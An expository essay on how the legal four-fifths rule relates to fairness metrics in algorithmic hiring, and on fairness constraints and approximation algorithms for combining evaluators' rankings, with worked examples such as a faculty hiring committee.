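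The last two changes can reverse the answer. Suppose an employer selects 20 per cent of a majority group and 30 per cent of a minority. The formula gives 1.5 and finds no disparate impact, but under the Guidelines the majority's rate is only 67 per cent of the highest. Now suppose the employer selects 40 of 100 white applicants, 30 of 50 Asian applicants and 10 of 50 Black applicants. If the programmer puts everyone who is not white into one group, that group's rate is also 40 per cent and the ratio is 1. Under the Guidelines, the Black applicants' rate is a third of the highest. The two tests also differ when the ratio is exactly 0.8, as with rates of 50 and 40 per cent. The formula counts this as disparate impact, but the agencies' rule catches only ratios below 0.8.

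Some of these faults are easy to fix. Comparing every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, as the Guidelines do, resolves both examples. Watkins and Chen doubt that correcting the formula is enough, because it would still stand in for a whole legal inquiry. They want computer scientists to stop calling the formula "disparate impact".

Watkins and Chen also looked at software packages that developers use to check models for bias. Aequitas and IBM's AI Fairness 360 both suggested the 80 per cent threshold, and Aequitas extended it to other measures, such as the false positive rate, for which it has no legal basis. Watkins and Chen counted more than 600,000 downloads of such packages by February 2022, but over half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which suggested no threshold and which they praise for its care. However, they found one Fairlearn user who wanted a threshold and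 borrowed the 80 per cent figure from IBM's package.

They show that the confusion is common, but not that it has harmed applicants. They acknowledge that they have no data on the effects of the packages, and that Feldman and colleagues described their own choice of values as a notational convenience. They also call the four-fifths rule much less demanding than the law, which is true for large pools but not for ten posts, where the rule is more demanding.

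### The ratio as a target

Raghavan and Kim also object to how developers use "statistical parity tests", their term for all tests that compare selection rates, including significance tests. A court applies such a test to past decisions about real applicants, but a developer uses it to decide which model to build, and so has a reason to design the model to pass. Developers commonly build a model, compare its selection rates, remove the data that contribute most to any gap, and repeat until the model passes. They may do this in good faith, but a model that passes also makes it harder for a plaintiff to get past the first step of a disparate impact case.

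Whether a model passes depends on the data used to test it. A developer does not yet have the real applicants and has to guess what they will be like. A model that passes on data from New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. A developer can also improve the ratio of selection rates by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data, or avoid a statistically significant result by using a smaller sample, without changing what happens to anyone who applies.

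Parity tests also don't measure whether the model's predictions are accurate. Suppose a model predicts which applicants will stay for two years, and selects 30 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. If it predicts well for men but selects women almost at random, the ratio of their selection rates is still 1. Many of the women hired will then leave early, and the employer may conclude that women are a poor risk.

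A developer can check for this before the model is in use, because the training data record who stayed. Once the employer is using the model, nobody can observe how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. Raghavan and Kim therefore propose that audits before deployment report three things besides selection rates:

- how accurately the model predicts the outcome overall
- whether it is equally accurate for each group
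- whether people with the same score have the same outcomes whatever their group

They want to keep parity tests. All three measures take the recorded outcomes as correct, so they can miss a bias in supervisors' ratings, as a validation study can. A comparison of selection rates may then be the only sign of a problem. They also do not think that passing an audit should protect an employer from a later lawsuit, since that would give firms a reason to manipulate the audit.

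### Is a crude test still useful?

The argument for the four-fifths rule is that it is only a screen. It is easy to calculate and understand, and a false alarm need only lead to a closer look. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on hiring algorithms under Title VII, defended the rule on these grounds as a "practical and easy-to-administer" test for drawing an initial inference. It also warned employers that meeting the rule might not be enough to show that a procedure was lawful, and advised them to ask software vendors whether they had relied on the rule or on a test of statistical significance. The EEOC removed the document from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration.

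This defence is sound when the ratio is used for a first look, but much weaker when a vendor treats a passing ratio as proof of compliance, because nobody then looks more closely. The ratio has also lost most of its advantage in convenience. Investigators in 1972 could not easily run a significance test, but anyone with a spreadsheet now can.

Regulators' familiarity with the rule also matters less than it did. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its interpretation of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. Other agencies' versions would remain in place. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal personnel office has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective July 31. But private plaintiffs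 can still bring disparate-impact claims, and courts never depended on the agencies' rule to decide them.

### What the selection rates leave out

A low ratio does not show that the challenged practice caused the gap. Suppose a city hires half of the men and half of the women who apply to be drivers, and a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women who apply to be clerks. If 80 men and 20 women apply to be drivers, and 20 men and 80 women apply to be clerks, the city hires 42 of the 100 men and 18 of the 100 women. The ratio is 43 per cent and the gap is 3.7 standard errors, but the gap arises only because most of the women applied for the job with the lower hiring rate and most of the men applied for the other. A significance test can make chance an unlikely explanation for a gap, but it cannot show which of the other possible explanations is correct.

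The ratio of selection rates doesn't measure whether a selection procedure is valid. An employer that draws names at random will tend to pass the four-fifths rule, while one with an excellent test may fail. A model with a ratio of 82 per cent also passes, even if the developer rejected an equally accurate one with a ratio of 95 per cent. The EEOC warned in its 2023 guidance that an employer could be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm considered during development. Under the Guidelines, however, the duty to look for alternatives comes with the duty to validate, and an employer normally has neither duty if its selection rates show no adverse impact.

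Every selection rate depends on who counts as an applicant. An employer with 40 posts might hire 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. If it then advertises more widely to women, so that 200 apply, and hires 23 of them and 17 of the 100 men, it has hired more women than before, but the ratio of women's selection rate to men's has fallen from 1 to 0.68. A reputation for turning women away can raise the ratio, because women who expect to be rejected don't apply and so aren't counted. Raghavan and Kim raise a harder case, in which nobody has applied and a program searches a website's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter. The pool could be everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications, and the same ten recommendations may pass or fail depending on which pool is used.

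## What fairness constraints can a combined ranking be given?

A selection rate describes the result at one cutoff, but an employer can set the cutoff anywhere in a ranking. Computer scientists have defined fairness constraints that apply at a single cutoff, at every cutoff, or to the ranking as a whole. Many of these researchers cite disparate impact or the four-fifths rule, but few of their constraints guarantee that the ratio of selection rates will be at least four-fifths when the employer makes its offers.

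### How the ratio depends on the cutoff

In Wei and colleagues' faculty example, the committee's consensus ranking is FFFMMMMMMFFF, where F is a woman and M is a man. If the university has three posts and everyone accepts, the men's selection rate is zero. With six posts the rates are equal, and with nine the women's rate is half the men's. The ranking meets the four-fifths rule at only three of its 12 possible cutoffs (6, 11 and 12).

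None of this is strong evidence of bias. If the 12 names were in random order, the first three would all be the same sex 18 per cent of the time, and so would the last three.

The university can also improve the ratio without imposing any constraint, by choosing among rankings that fit the committee's views equally well. Park, one of the men, ties two votes to two with each of the five people placed above him, so the university can move him to any place from first to sixth without increasing the Kemeny distance. In three of these six possible rankings, Park is among the top three, and the ratio at three posts is 0.5 instead of 0.

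### Floors and ceilings in the top-k

The most direct constraint sets a minimum and a maximum number of people from each group in the top-k. Chakraborty, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Rank Aggregation*, call the minimum "minority protection" and the maximum "restricted dominance". The designer chooses two fractions for each group i, a floor αᵢ and a ceiling βᵢ, and the ranking must satisfy

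⌊αᵢk⌋ ≤ number from group i in the top k ≤ ⌈βᵢk⌉,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up. With a floor of 0.4 and a ceiling of 0.6, each of two groups gets between four and six of the first ten places.

Chakraborty and colleagues write that disparate impact inspired this notion of fairness, but the laws they give as examples fix a share of places in advance. India reserves 10 per cent of recruitment to government posts for people from economically weaker sections, and Spain requires that women make up 40 per cent of the candidates for election in large voting districts. *Fairness in Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of affirmative action in South African employment. A floor in the top-k is closer to a quota than to disparate-impact law, which fixes no share and allows an employer to defend an unequal result by showing that the practice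 behind it is job related.

A floor can guarantee the four-fifths ratio if it is high enough. Suppose women are a fraction w of the applicants and receive x of the k places. Their selection rate is at least four-fifths of the men's when

x/k ≥ 0.8w / (1 − 0.2w).

If half of the applicants are women, they need 44.4 per cent of the places. If a fifth are women, they need 16.7 per cent. Rounding down can make the floor too low. In a top 10, 44.4 per cent is 4.44 people, which the formula rounds to four, but four women and six men give a ratio of only 0.67. The designer therefore has to round up to five. Protecting men in the same way requires a ceiling on the number of women.

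A constraint on how many people from each group make a cutoff does not control the order above it. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking*, illustrate this with a university that will interview the top four of eight applicants, four men and four women, in order of score. The top four are man, man, woman, man. To get two women into the top four, the university swaps the man in fourth place with the woman in fifth. The first two interviews still go to men, and if the university fills its places as it goes, none may be left when it interviews the women. Requiring proportional numbers at every point in the list also moves the higher-scoring woman from third place to second.

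Chakraborty and colleagues define versions of the constraint that cover several cutoffs. The strict version applies the floor and ceiling at every cutoff from k onwards. A weaker version, block fairness, applies them only at lengths where the floors and ceilings are whole numbers of people. If two groups must each have exactly half the places, block fairness checks the ranking at every second place. With other proportions, the checks can be very far apart. Wei and colleagues' 12 applicants include three junior, four mid-career and five senior candidates, and exact proportions first give whole numbers at length 12. A block constraint with those proportions would accept any order, because its only check would cover all 12 applicants.

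### Proportions at every prefix

Proportionate fairness, or p-fairness, requires each group to be represented proportionally at every cutoff. If a group is a fraction f of the candidates, then for every k from 1 to the length of the list, the number of its members in the top k must be fk, rounded either down or up. With the seniority groups above, the proportional shares of the top three are 0.75 junior, 1 mid-career and 1.25 senior candidates. The top three of a p-fair list therefore contain at most one junior, exactly one mid-career and one or two senior candidates.

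The condition comes from outside discrimination law. Wei and colleagues trace it to the "chairman assignment problem", in which a union picks a chairman each year from one of several states and wants each state's share of chairmen to stay proportional to its weight. Computer scientists later used it to share processor time. Wei and colleagues justify it for hiring on the practical ground that the university does not know who will decline, or therefore how far down the list its offers will go. They describe it as a stronger form of statistical parity, the requirement that groups receive a favourable outcome in proportion to their numbers.

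The p-fair ranking of the 12 applicants is FMFMFMMFMFMF. It matches the committee's views less closely than the unconstrained ranking does, but it keeps the groups much closer together.

| Posts filled | Unconstrained: women, men | Ratio of rates | p-fair: women, men | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3, 2 | 0.67 | 3, 2 | 0.67 |
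| 6 | 3, 3 | 1 | 3, 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 3, 4 | 0.75 | 3, 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 3, 5 | 0.60 | 4, 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 3, 6 | 0.50 | 4, 5 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 5, 6 | 0.83 | 5, 6 | 0.83 |

When the two groups are the same size, the p-fair list still fails the four-fifths rule with one, three, five or seven posts, because an odd number of hires cannot be split equally. With three posts, for example, the closest to an equal split is two women and one man. For an odd number of posts k, the best possible ratio of selection rates is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which reaches 0.8 at nine posts.

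The ratio takes longer to settle when one group is small. Suppose 20 of 200 applicants belong to a minority. After 19 offers, a p-fair list may include one of the 20 and 18 of the other 180, for a ratio of 0.5. P-fairness guarantees a ratio of at least four-fifths only from the 40th place on. Wei and colleagues also define a relaxed version that lets each group's count be off by up to δ more people. With δ = 1 and equal numbers of men and women, the top four may contain three men and one woman.

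The fraction f is the group's share of the people on the list, which may differ from its share of those who applied. For this reason, *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes rankings of a whole population from rankings of a subset. In the earlier example of a city with 200 applicants of each sex, the screening model passed 70 men and 30 women. If the final list of 30 has the same proportions, p-fairness gives women three of the ten posts. Men and women on the list are then selected at equal rates, but the selection rate for all women who applied is 43 per cent of the men's, exactly the disparity the screening model produced.

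The designer could instead set f to the women's share of applicants, but it is not always clear in law which comparison is right. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in an earlier version of *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of firefighters hired from all over New York City to serve Brooklyn. One could compare the share of women among them with the share in Brooklyn or in the whole city. Courts have rejected some claims because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population.

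### A binomial test of every prefix

P-fairness rejects many lists that could easily arise by chance. Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, set a looser condition based on a significance test. They choose a target share p for the protected group and imagine filling each place by an independent coin toss that selects a protected candidate with probability p. If the top k contain x protected candidates, the list passes at that point when

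F(x; k, p) > α,

where F is the probability that k tosses would produce x or fewer protected candidates and α is the significance level. The ranking must pass for every k down to the end of the list.

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a top-10 needs at least three protected candidates, because ten tosses of a fair coin give two or fewer heads 5.5 per cent of the time, which is below the 10 per cent threshold, and three or fewer 17 per cent of the time. The list must also contain at least one protected candidate by fourth place, two by seventh and three by ninth.

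Zehlike and colleagues apply the test to search results from XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. A search for economists in January 2017 returned a woman in first place, followed by nine men, although women made up 27 per cent of the top 40. With a target of 40 per cent, the test requires at least two women in the first nine places, so this list fails.

The faculty ranking FFFMMMMMMFFF passes with a target of one half, whichever sex is treated as protected. The first man arrives at fourth place, exactly when the test requires one, and the three women at the top are just enough to meet the requirement at ninth place. (The test is meant for a short list drawn from a large pool, so this is only an illustration.)

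Testing every prefix gives a list many chances to fail. Lists made by fair coin tosses fail somewhere in the first ten places about 13 per cent of the time, rather than the intended 10 per cent. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by making each test more lenient. For a list of 100 with p = 0.5, they lower the significance level of each test from 0.1 to about 0.02, which reduces the minimum number of protected candidates in the first ten places from three to two.

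FA\*IR describes the condition as reflecting a legal principle of "group under-representation in obtaining a benefit", and relates it to disparate impact, which it says forbids proportions that are too different without requiring equal ones. Of all the constraints, this comes nearest to the way courts use statistics. But a court usually compares the result with the pool of people who were available, while FA\*IR compares it with a target that the designer chooses, which may come from a statute or a voluntary commitment. FA\*IR also protects only one group, and would accept a list made up entirely of that group.

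More seriously, a court uses the test to examine past selections, whereas FA\*IR uses it to build the list. Its algorithm ranks candidates by score and moves a protected candidate up only when the number of protected candidates would otherwise fall below the minimum. If the protected group tends to score low, every list will have roughly the minimum. Chance easily explains three protected candidates out of ten in one year, but in the city's case it doesn't explain the same split five years in a row. An employer could therefore pass the test every year and still produce a record that a plaintiff could use.

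### Comparing pairs from different groups

Pairwise statistical parity, which Kuhlman and Rundensteiner proposed in 2020, ignores cutoffs. It looks at every pair made up of one person from each group. For women and men, let W be the number of pairs in which the woman ranks higher and M the number in which the man does. The measure is

|W − M| / (number of women × number of men),

and a ranking has parity when this is 0. A designer can also set a limit above 0.

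The 12 applicants form 36 such pairs. In FFFMMMMMMFFF, the three women at the top each outrank all six men, so they win 18 pairs, and the three women at the bottom win none. The men win the other 18, so the ranking has perfect parity even though a university with three posts would hire no men. Wei and colleagues use the example to show that pairwise parity does not imply p-fairness. Moving Park to first place worsens pairwise parity, since men then win 21 pairs and women 15, but it improves the ratio at three posts from 0 to 0.5.

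The measure makes more sense when every place on the list matters. Cachel and colleagues mention funding and scholarships, where someone who ranks slightly lower may receive slightly less. The measure is poorly suited to hiring, where a candidate just below the cutoff and one at the bottom both get nothing.

### Several characteristics at once

Pairwise parity in its original form handles only two groups. MANI-Rank, the set of criteria that Cachel and colleagues designed, extends it to several characteristics. It uses the measure that they applied to the students' examination scores, the share of mixed pairs (one member of a group G and one outsider) in which the member ranks higher:

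FPR(G) = pairs in which a member of G outranks an outsider / (|G| × (n − |G|)).

Here |G| is the size of the group and n the number of candidates. The favoured pair representation (FPR) runs from 0 for a group entirely at the bottom to 1 for a group entirely at the top. Because the formula divides by the group's number of mixed pairs, FPRs are comparable across groups of different sizes. The attribute rank parity (ARP) of a characteristic such as race is the largest gap in FPR between any two of its groups. The intersectional rank parity (IRP) is the largest gap in FPR between any two groups defined by all the characteristics together, such as Black women. A ranking satisfies MANI-Rank if every ARP and the IRP are at most a threshold Δ.

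An employer needs the intersectional condition because equality by race and by sex can conceal a large gap. Suppose eight people apply, two each from four groups, and rank as follows:

1. White man
2. Black woman
3. Black woman
4. White man
5. Black man
6. White woman
7. White woman
8. Black man

Men, women, Black candidates and white candidates each have an FPR of exactly 0.5, but white men and Black women score 0.83, while Black men and white women score 0.17. An employer with four posts hires two white men and two Black women. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates by race, sex or ethnic group, so its usual comparisons would miss the exclusion of Black men and white women. Cachel and colleagues conclude from their simulations that, to be sure of controlling any one characteristic or the intersection, a designer must constrain it explicitly.

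The MANI-Rank paper cites labour and civil rights law as the reason for protecting each characteristic separately, and Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on intersectionality as the reason for also protecting their combination. It mentions the EEOC's 80 per cent rule as a possible target, but Δ cannot express that rule because Δ limits a difference calculated over the whole ranking, not a ratio at a cutoff. For example, the faculty ranking FFFMMMMMMFFF satisfies MANI-Rank for sex with Δ = 0, even though women hold all of the first three places.

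Intersectional groups also get small quickly. Cachel and colleagues simulate 90 candidates in 15 groups of six, formed from five races and three genders. If an employer hires ten candidates, at least five groups will have no one hired, so no constraint could produce a four-fifths ratio among all 15.

### Equal exposure

A recruiter who reads down a list pays more attention to the names at the top. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) notes that counting people at fixed positions misses this, because a tiny difference in score can produce a large difference in visibility. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, therefore give each place j a weight, usually

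v(j) = 1 / log₂(1 + j).

A group's exposure is the average weight of its members' places in the ranking, where first place has a weight of 1, third 0.5 and tenth 0.29. The simplest constraint requires all groups to have equal exposure.

In their example, a website shows employers three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, followed by three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, so a difference of 0.03 in average relevance has cost the women 45 per cent of the exposure that the men receive. (Singh and Joachims put the loss at 30 per cent, but their formula gives 45.)

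They also define two constraints that take relevance into account. The "disparate treatment" constraint requires each group's exposure to be proportional to its average relevance. In the example, this would give the women about 96 per cent of the men's exposure instead of 55 per cent. The "disparate impact" constraint applies the same rule to the rate at which employers click on a group's profiles, which is estimated by multiplying each person's exposure by their relevance.

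The two names are misleading for a lawyer. Singh and Joachims use "treatment" partly in the sense of an experiment, where showing someone's profile is the treatment and a click is the effect. A website that never looked at anyone's sex could violate their disparate treatment constraint, and one that moved people up or down because of their sex could satisfy it. The law would count only the second as disparate treatment.

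The method usually achieves these conditions by drawing at random from several rankings. Exposure is then equal on average, which suits a website that answers thousands of searches, but an employer with one vacancy sees only one ranking, which may be quite unequal.

In *Fairer Together*, Cachel and Rundensteiner (2023) apply the idea to consensus rankings and require a single list to meet the condition. They divide the exposure of the least exposed group by that of the most exposed group and set a minimum for the ratio. They chose a ratio partly because it resembles the four-fifths rule, and they suggest thinking of exposure as the probability that a candidate is hired.

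The usual logarithmic weights can reasonably be interpreted as probabilities of selection if employers sample a list unpredictably, but not if they fill k posts from the top. When they fill posts from the top, the probability is 1 for the first k places and 0 for the rest. With those probabilities as weights, a group's average exposure is its selection rate, and the exposure ratio is the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. With logarithmic weights, twelfth place counts for 27 per cent as much as first, even when the person there has no chance of a job.

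### Why exposure and representation conflict

Equalizing exposure can produce very unequal hiring because first place gets so much of the exposure. If six women and six men are ranked FMMMMMMFFFFF, the woman at the top gets enough exposure to bring the women's average to 93 per cent of the men's. An employer filling seven posts from the top of this ranking hires all six men and one woman. A six-to-one split in favour of either sex would happen by chance only 1.5 per cent of the time.

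The table compares this order with three rankings of the faculty applicants. The pairwise gap is 0 at parity, and the other columns are 1 at equality.

| Order | Ratio of rates, 3 posts | Ratio of rates, 7 posts | Ratio of rates, 9 posts | Pairwise gap | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFFMMMMMMFFF (unconstrained) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.72 |
| MFFFMMMMMFFF (Park first) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
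| FMFMFMMFMFMF (p-fair) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.84 |
| FMMMMMMFFFFF | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The last order has the best exposure ratio and the worst pairwise gap. A university that used pairwise parity to choose among its six equally good consensus rankings would pick FFFMMMMMMFFF, which has the lowest exposure ratio of the six. Cachel and Rundensteiner found a similar conflict in their experiments, where the pairwise method and the p-fairness method of Wei and colleagues both sometimes produced a larger exposure gap than the ordinary Kemeny ranking.

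One list can sometimes satisfy both p-fairness and a minimum exposure ratio of 0.8. With three women (F) and three men (M), the orders FMFMFM and FMMFMF are both p-fair, but their exposure ratios are 0.75 and 0.85, so only the second meets both constraints. With two women and two men, no order reaches 0.8.

The choice of measure therefore matters at least as much as the threshold, and there is no general agreement on how to choose. Schumacher and colleagues checked 11 fairness measures against 13 properties such a measure might be expected to have, and found that most satisfied only a few. The results were worst for rankings of a complete pool of candidates, which is how Schumacher and colleagues classify rankings of job applicants. Some measures that average the gaps in representation over many cutoffs cannot show which group is disadvantaged, because they ignore the direction of each gap.

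### Which constraints guarantee a four-fifths ratio?

If the employer knows how many people it will select, a floor and ceiling at that cutoff can guarantee the ratio, provided that the floor is high enough and the ceiling low enough after rounding. This assumes that everyone above the cutoff accepts. P-fairness can be used without knowing the cutoff in advance, but it guarantees the ratio only once the list is long enough. With two equal groups, the list needs at least nine places, and it must be longer if one group is small.

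FA\*IR does not guarantee a four-fifths ratio of selection rates on short lists. Its minimum of three in ten gives a ratio of 0.43 when the groups are equal in size. Even without the correction for repeated tests, the minimum reaches four-fifths only at about 150 places. Pairwise parity, MANI-Rank and equal exposure with logarithmic weights do not guarantee any ratio at a given cutoff.

FA\*IR does not guarantee a four-fifths ratio, but that is not necessarily a fault. It tolerates differences that chance easily explains, so it better matches the evidence courts want. But a designer who needs to show a regulator a particular ratio should constrain that ratio directly.

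*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) applies the 80 per cent threshold to the share of candidates who keep their place in a top-10 when a variant of the application data replaces the reference version. The values for nine variants ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, so all of them passed. The denominator is always 1, because the reference list is compared with itself. The ratio is a useful measure of how stable the list is, but the four-fifths rule compares the selection rates of two groups of applicants.

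### Why none of them measures job-relatedness

In the p-fair faculty ranking, Amy is first and Jazmine last. Every member of the committee put Jazmine 11th or 12th. If the university swapped the two women, the order of the sexes would still be FMFMFMMFMFMF, so the selection rates, pairwise gap and exposure ratio would not change. The same is true of any swap within a group. These constraints use only the group labels and their positions, so they cannot show whether the people at the top are good at the job. A validated test and a lottery would get the same result if they produced the same pattern of group labels.

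The rest of the ranking method has to supply the information about merit. In rank aggregation, it comes from the distance to the input rankings, which would rise sharply if Amy and Jazmine swapped places. But that distance measures agreement with the evaluators, so if all four relied on an interview that predicts nothing, the consensus ranking could match theirs perfectly and still not be job related. FA\*IR instead takes a qualification score for each candidate and ranks the members of each group by that score. Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge that the score may itself reflect discrimination, as flying hours would if airlines gave female pilots fewer chances to fly.

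Singh and Joachims' two relevance-based constraints come closest to disparate impact law, since they allow a group more exposure if its members are more relevant. Simple equal exposure ignores relevance, so in their six-person example it would produce the same rankings even if the women's relevance fell to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. But relevance here means the share of employers who would find a candidate relevant, and Singh and Joachims note that a small gap in relevance could exist merely because 3 per cent of employers are biased. Under Title VII, an employer needs evidence about the job to justify a practice and cannot rely on other employers sharing its preferences.

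Another approach counts only qualified candidates. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* reports a measure of this kind alongside its top-10 ratio, and by both measures none of the nine variants had a disparate impact. Such a measure depends on a judgment of who is qualified, which is usually what the parties to a disparate-impact case dispute. An employer with strong evidence for its test may lawfully use a ranking that fails every constraint above. Even if the final list satisfies them all, an employer with no evidence for its test may be liable for an early screening stage.

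## How are fair combined rankings computed, and what do they cost?

Many rankings can satisfy the same fairness constraint. The faculty committee's six women and six men can form more than 33 million p-fair rankings, and 15 people of each sex can form about 6 × 10²⁸. An employer wants the one closest to the evaluators' rankings. Researchers have found algorithms that provably come close to it, and one that finds the closest ranking itself when only the top k positions matter. Their experiments measure how much agreement with the evaluators the fair rankings lose, but not whether the people selected are worse at the job.

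### The simple method and its guarantee

Wei and colleagues and, in *Fair Rank Aggregation*, Chakraborty and colleagues independently proposed the same simple method. It replaces each input ranking with the closest fair ranking, then keeps whichever of these has the smallest total distance to all the inputs. For the faculty committee, with sex as the protected characteristic, it gives these results:

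| Committee member | Distance to the closest p-fair ranking | Kemeny distance of that p-fair ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 56 |
| 2 | 3 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 56 |
| 4 | 9 | 52 |

The method returns the ranking derived from the second member's. Its Kemeny distance is 50, which is 9 per cent more than the best p-fair ranking's distance of 46.

The method's total distance to the input rankings is at most three times the optimum. To prove this, let π₁, …, πₙ be the input rankings and d the distance between two rankings. Let σ* be the best fair ranking and OPT its total distance to the inputs. The average distance from σ* to an input is OPT/n, so at least one input, πᵢ, is within OPT/n of σ*. Let σᵢ be the closest fair ranking to πᵢ. Since σ* is also fair, σᵢ is at least as close to πᵢ as σ* is, so d(σᵢ, πᵢ) is also at most OPT/n.

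The Kendall tau distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third ranking never shortens the distance between two others. For every input πⱼ, therefore,

d(σᵢ, πⱼ) ≤ d(σᵢ, πᵢ) + d(πᵢ, σ*) + d(σ*, πⱼ) ≤ OPT/n + OPT/n + d(σ*, πⱼ).

Adding this up over all n inputs gives at most OPT + OPT + OPT. The method returns σᵢ or a better ranking, so its total distance is at most 3 × OPT.

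The proof uses no property of the fairness constraint, and no property of the distance except the triangle inequality, so it also holds for the footrule. If a program can find the closest fair ranking only to within a factor c, the same reasoning gives a bound of c + 2. (A summary table by Wei and colleagues lists a factor of 2 for two groups, but their proof supports only 3, and in one of their tests the ratio reached 2.86.)

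Cachel and Rundensteiner object that the method gives one evaluator too much influence because it starts from that person's ranking. This is a strong objection to a faster version, which uses only one evaluator, picked at random, and would average 53.5 for the faculty committee. The full version uses every evaluator to choose among the fair rankings, but it never tests a compromise between them.

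### How to find the closest fair ranking

The simple method requires making a single ranking fair with as few changes as possible. For p-fairness with two groups, a greedy algorithm does this exactly. If a group makes up a fraction f of the candidates, its i-th member must appear between place ⌊(i − 1)/f⌋ + 1 and place ⌈i/f⌉. For example, if half the candidates are women and half are men, the first woman must be in first or second place, the second woman in third or fourth, and so on. The same applies to the men.

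The algorithm fills the list from the top. At each place, it compares the highest-ranked remaining woman with the highest-ranked remaining man. If this is the last place one of them is permitted to take, that person gets it. Otherwise, the place goes to whichever of the two the evaluator ranked higher.

The first committee member ranked three women at the top, Molly, Amy and Abigail, followed by six men. The algorithm keeps Molly first, but a man must appear by second place, so it moves Kim ahead of Amy and Abigail. The final ranking is Molly, Kim, Amy, Lee, Abigail, Park, Kabir, Aaliyah, Damien, Kiara, Andres, Jazmine. It reverses the member's order for six of the 66 pairs of applicants.

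No p-fair list is closer to the evaluator's ranking than the greedy one. If a list reverses the evaluator's order of two people of the same sex, swapping them brings it closer to that ranking without changing which positions go to men and which to women, so the closest list keeps the evaluator's order within each group. If such a list still differs from the greedy one, it must somewhere place a man and a woman next to each other in the reverse of the evaluator's order, when the constraint would allow them to swap. Swapping these neighbours changes the relative order of only that pair, so the distance falls by one.

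With more groups, the greedy rule can miss the closest fair ranking. Wei and colleagues give an example with 20 items in four groups, where the greedy list has a distance of 7 and the best list has a distance of 5. The greedy rule gives fourth place to an item that could have gone anywhere, because that item ranked just above one that had to appear by fifth place. As a result, the evaluator's second-ranked item falls to seventh place instead of fifth. Wei and colleagues also describe an exact algorithm, but its running time roughly doubles with each extra group. A faster algorithm minimizes the footrule instead, which guarantees a Kendall tau distance of at most twice the minimum.

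A constraint at a single cutoff is easier. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a greedy algorithm then works for any number of groups:

1. Take the highest-ranked members of each group until every group has its minimum.
2. Fill the remaining places in the top-k in the evaluator's order, skipping anyone whose group has reached its maximum.
3. Keep the evaluator's order within the top-k and within the rest.

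If the top four must contain two women and two men, the first member's list becomes Molly, Amy, Kim, Lee, Abigail and so on. Two pairs change order, compared with six under p-fairness. Chakraborty and colleagues originally claimed an exact algorithm for a constraint at every length beyond k. They later found errors in their handling of rounding and limited the result to block fairness, which checks only lengths that need no rounding.

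### Why exact Kemeny aggregation is hard

Finding the best compromise among several rankings is hard even without a fairness constraint, although making a single ranking fair is easy. Minimizing the Kemeny distance is NP-hard for four or more input rankings, which means a fast algorithm that always solved it would also give fast algorithms for a very large class of other problems, many of which have no known fast algorithm.

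The difficulty comes from majority cycles. Any combined ranking must overrule at least one majority in each cycle, and when many cycles overlap, the best way to break one depends on how the others are broken. A fairness constraint cannot make the general problem easier, because the problem without the constraint is the special case in which all candidates belong to one group.

NP-hardness describes how hard the worst cases become as lists grow, but many hiring lists are short. An integer program can find the exact optimum, using a yes-or-no variable for which candidate in each pair ranks higher and constraints that rule out cycles. In *Improved Rank Aggregation under Fairness Constraint*, Chakraborty and colleagues used such a program within a larger algorithm on rankings of roughly 50 football players. It took 13 to 267 seconds on a laptop, while an approximate version took less than a tenth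 of a second. An employer with 30 finalists can wait a few minutes, so approximation matters more for a job website or a large admissions system.

Cachel and Rundensteiner extend the integer program to equal exposure. A candidate's position depends only on how many others rank below them, so the program can calculate each person's exposure from the pairwise variables. For longer lists, they offer an approximate method that first computes an ordinary consensus ranking, then swaps candidates until the groups' exposure is sufficiently equal.

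### Getting within a factor of two

In 2025 Chakraborty and colleagues improved the guarantee for Kendall tau from 3 to 2 + ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small but smaller values require more computing time. Their result covers floors and ceilings at a single cutoff. The algorithm first selects the top k applicants, then orders them and the remaining applicants separately.

The algorithm chooses the top-k by each candidate's average place in the input rankings. It fills each group's minimum with the members who have the best averages, then fills the remaining places by average, subject to the maximums. This minimizes the number of times an evaluator preferred someone below the cutoff to someone above it. Replacing one person in the top-k with someone outside it changes that number by the difference between the sums of their places, so swapping in a candidate with a better average always lowers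 it. The algorithm then orders the top-k and the remaining candidates separately, using an existing method for unconstrained rankings that comes within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum.

The guarantee follows from counting disagreements across the cutoff and within the two parts separately. The best fair ranking also divides the candidates into a permissible top-k and a remainder. The algorithm finds the division with the fewest disagreements across the cutoff, so these total at most OPT. Within the two parts, it produces almost as few disagreements as any ordering could, including the candidates' order in the best fair ranking, so these total at most (1 + ε) × OPT.

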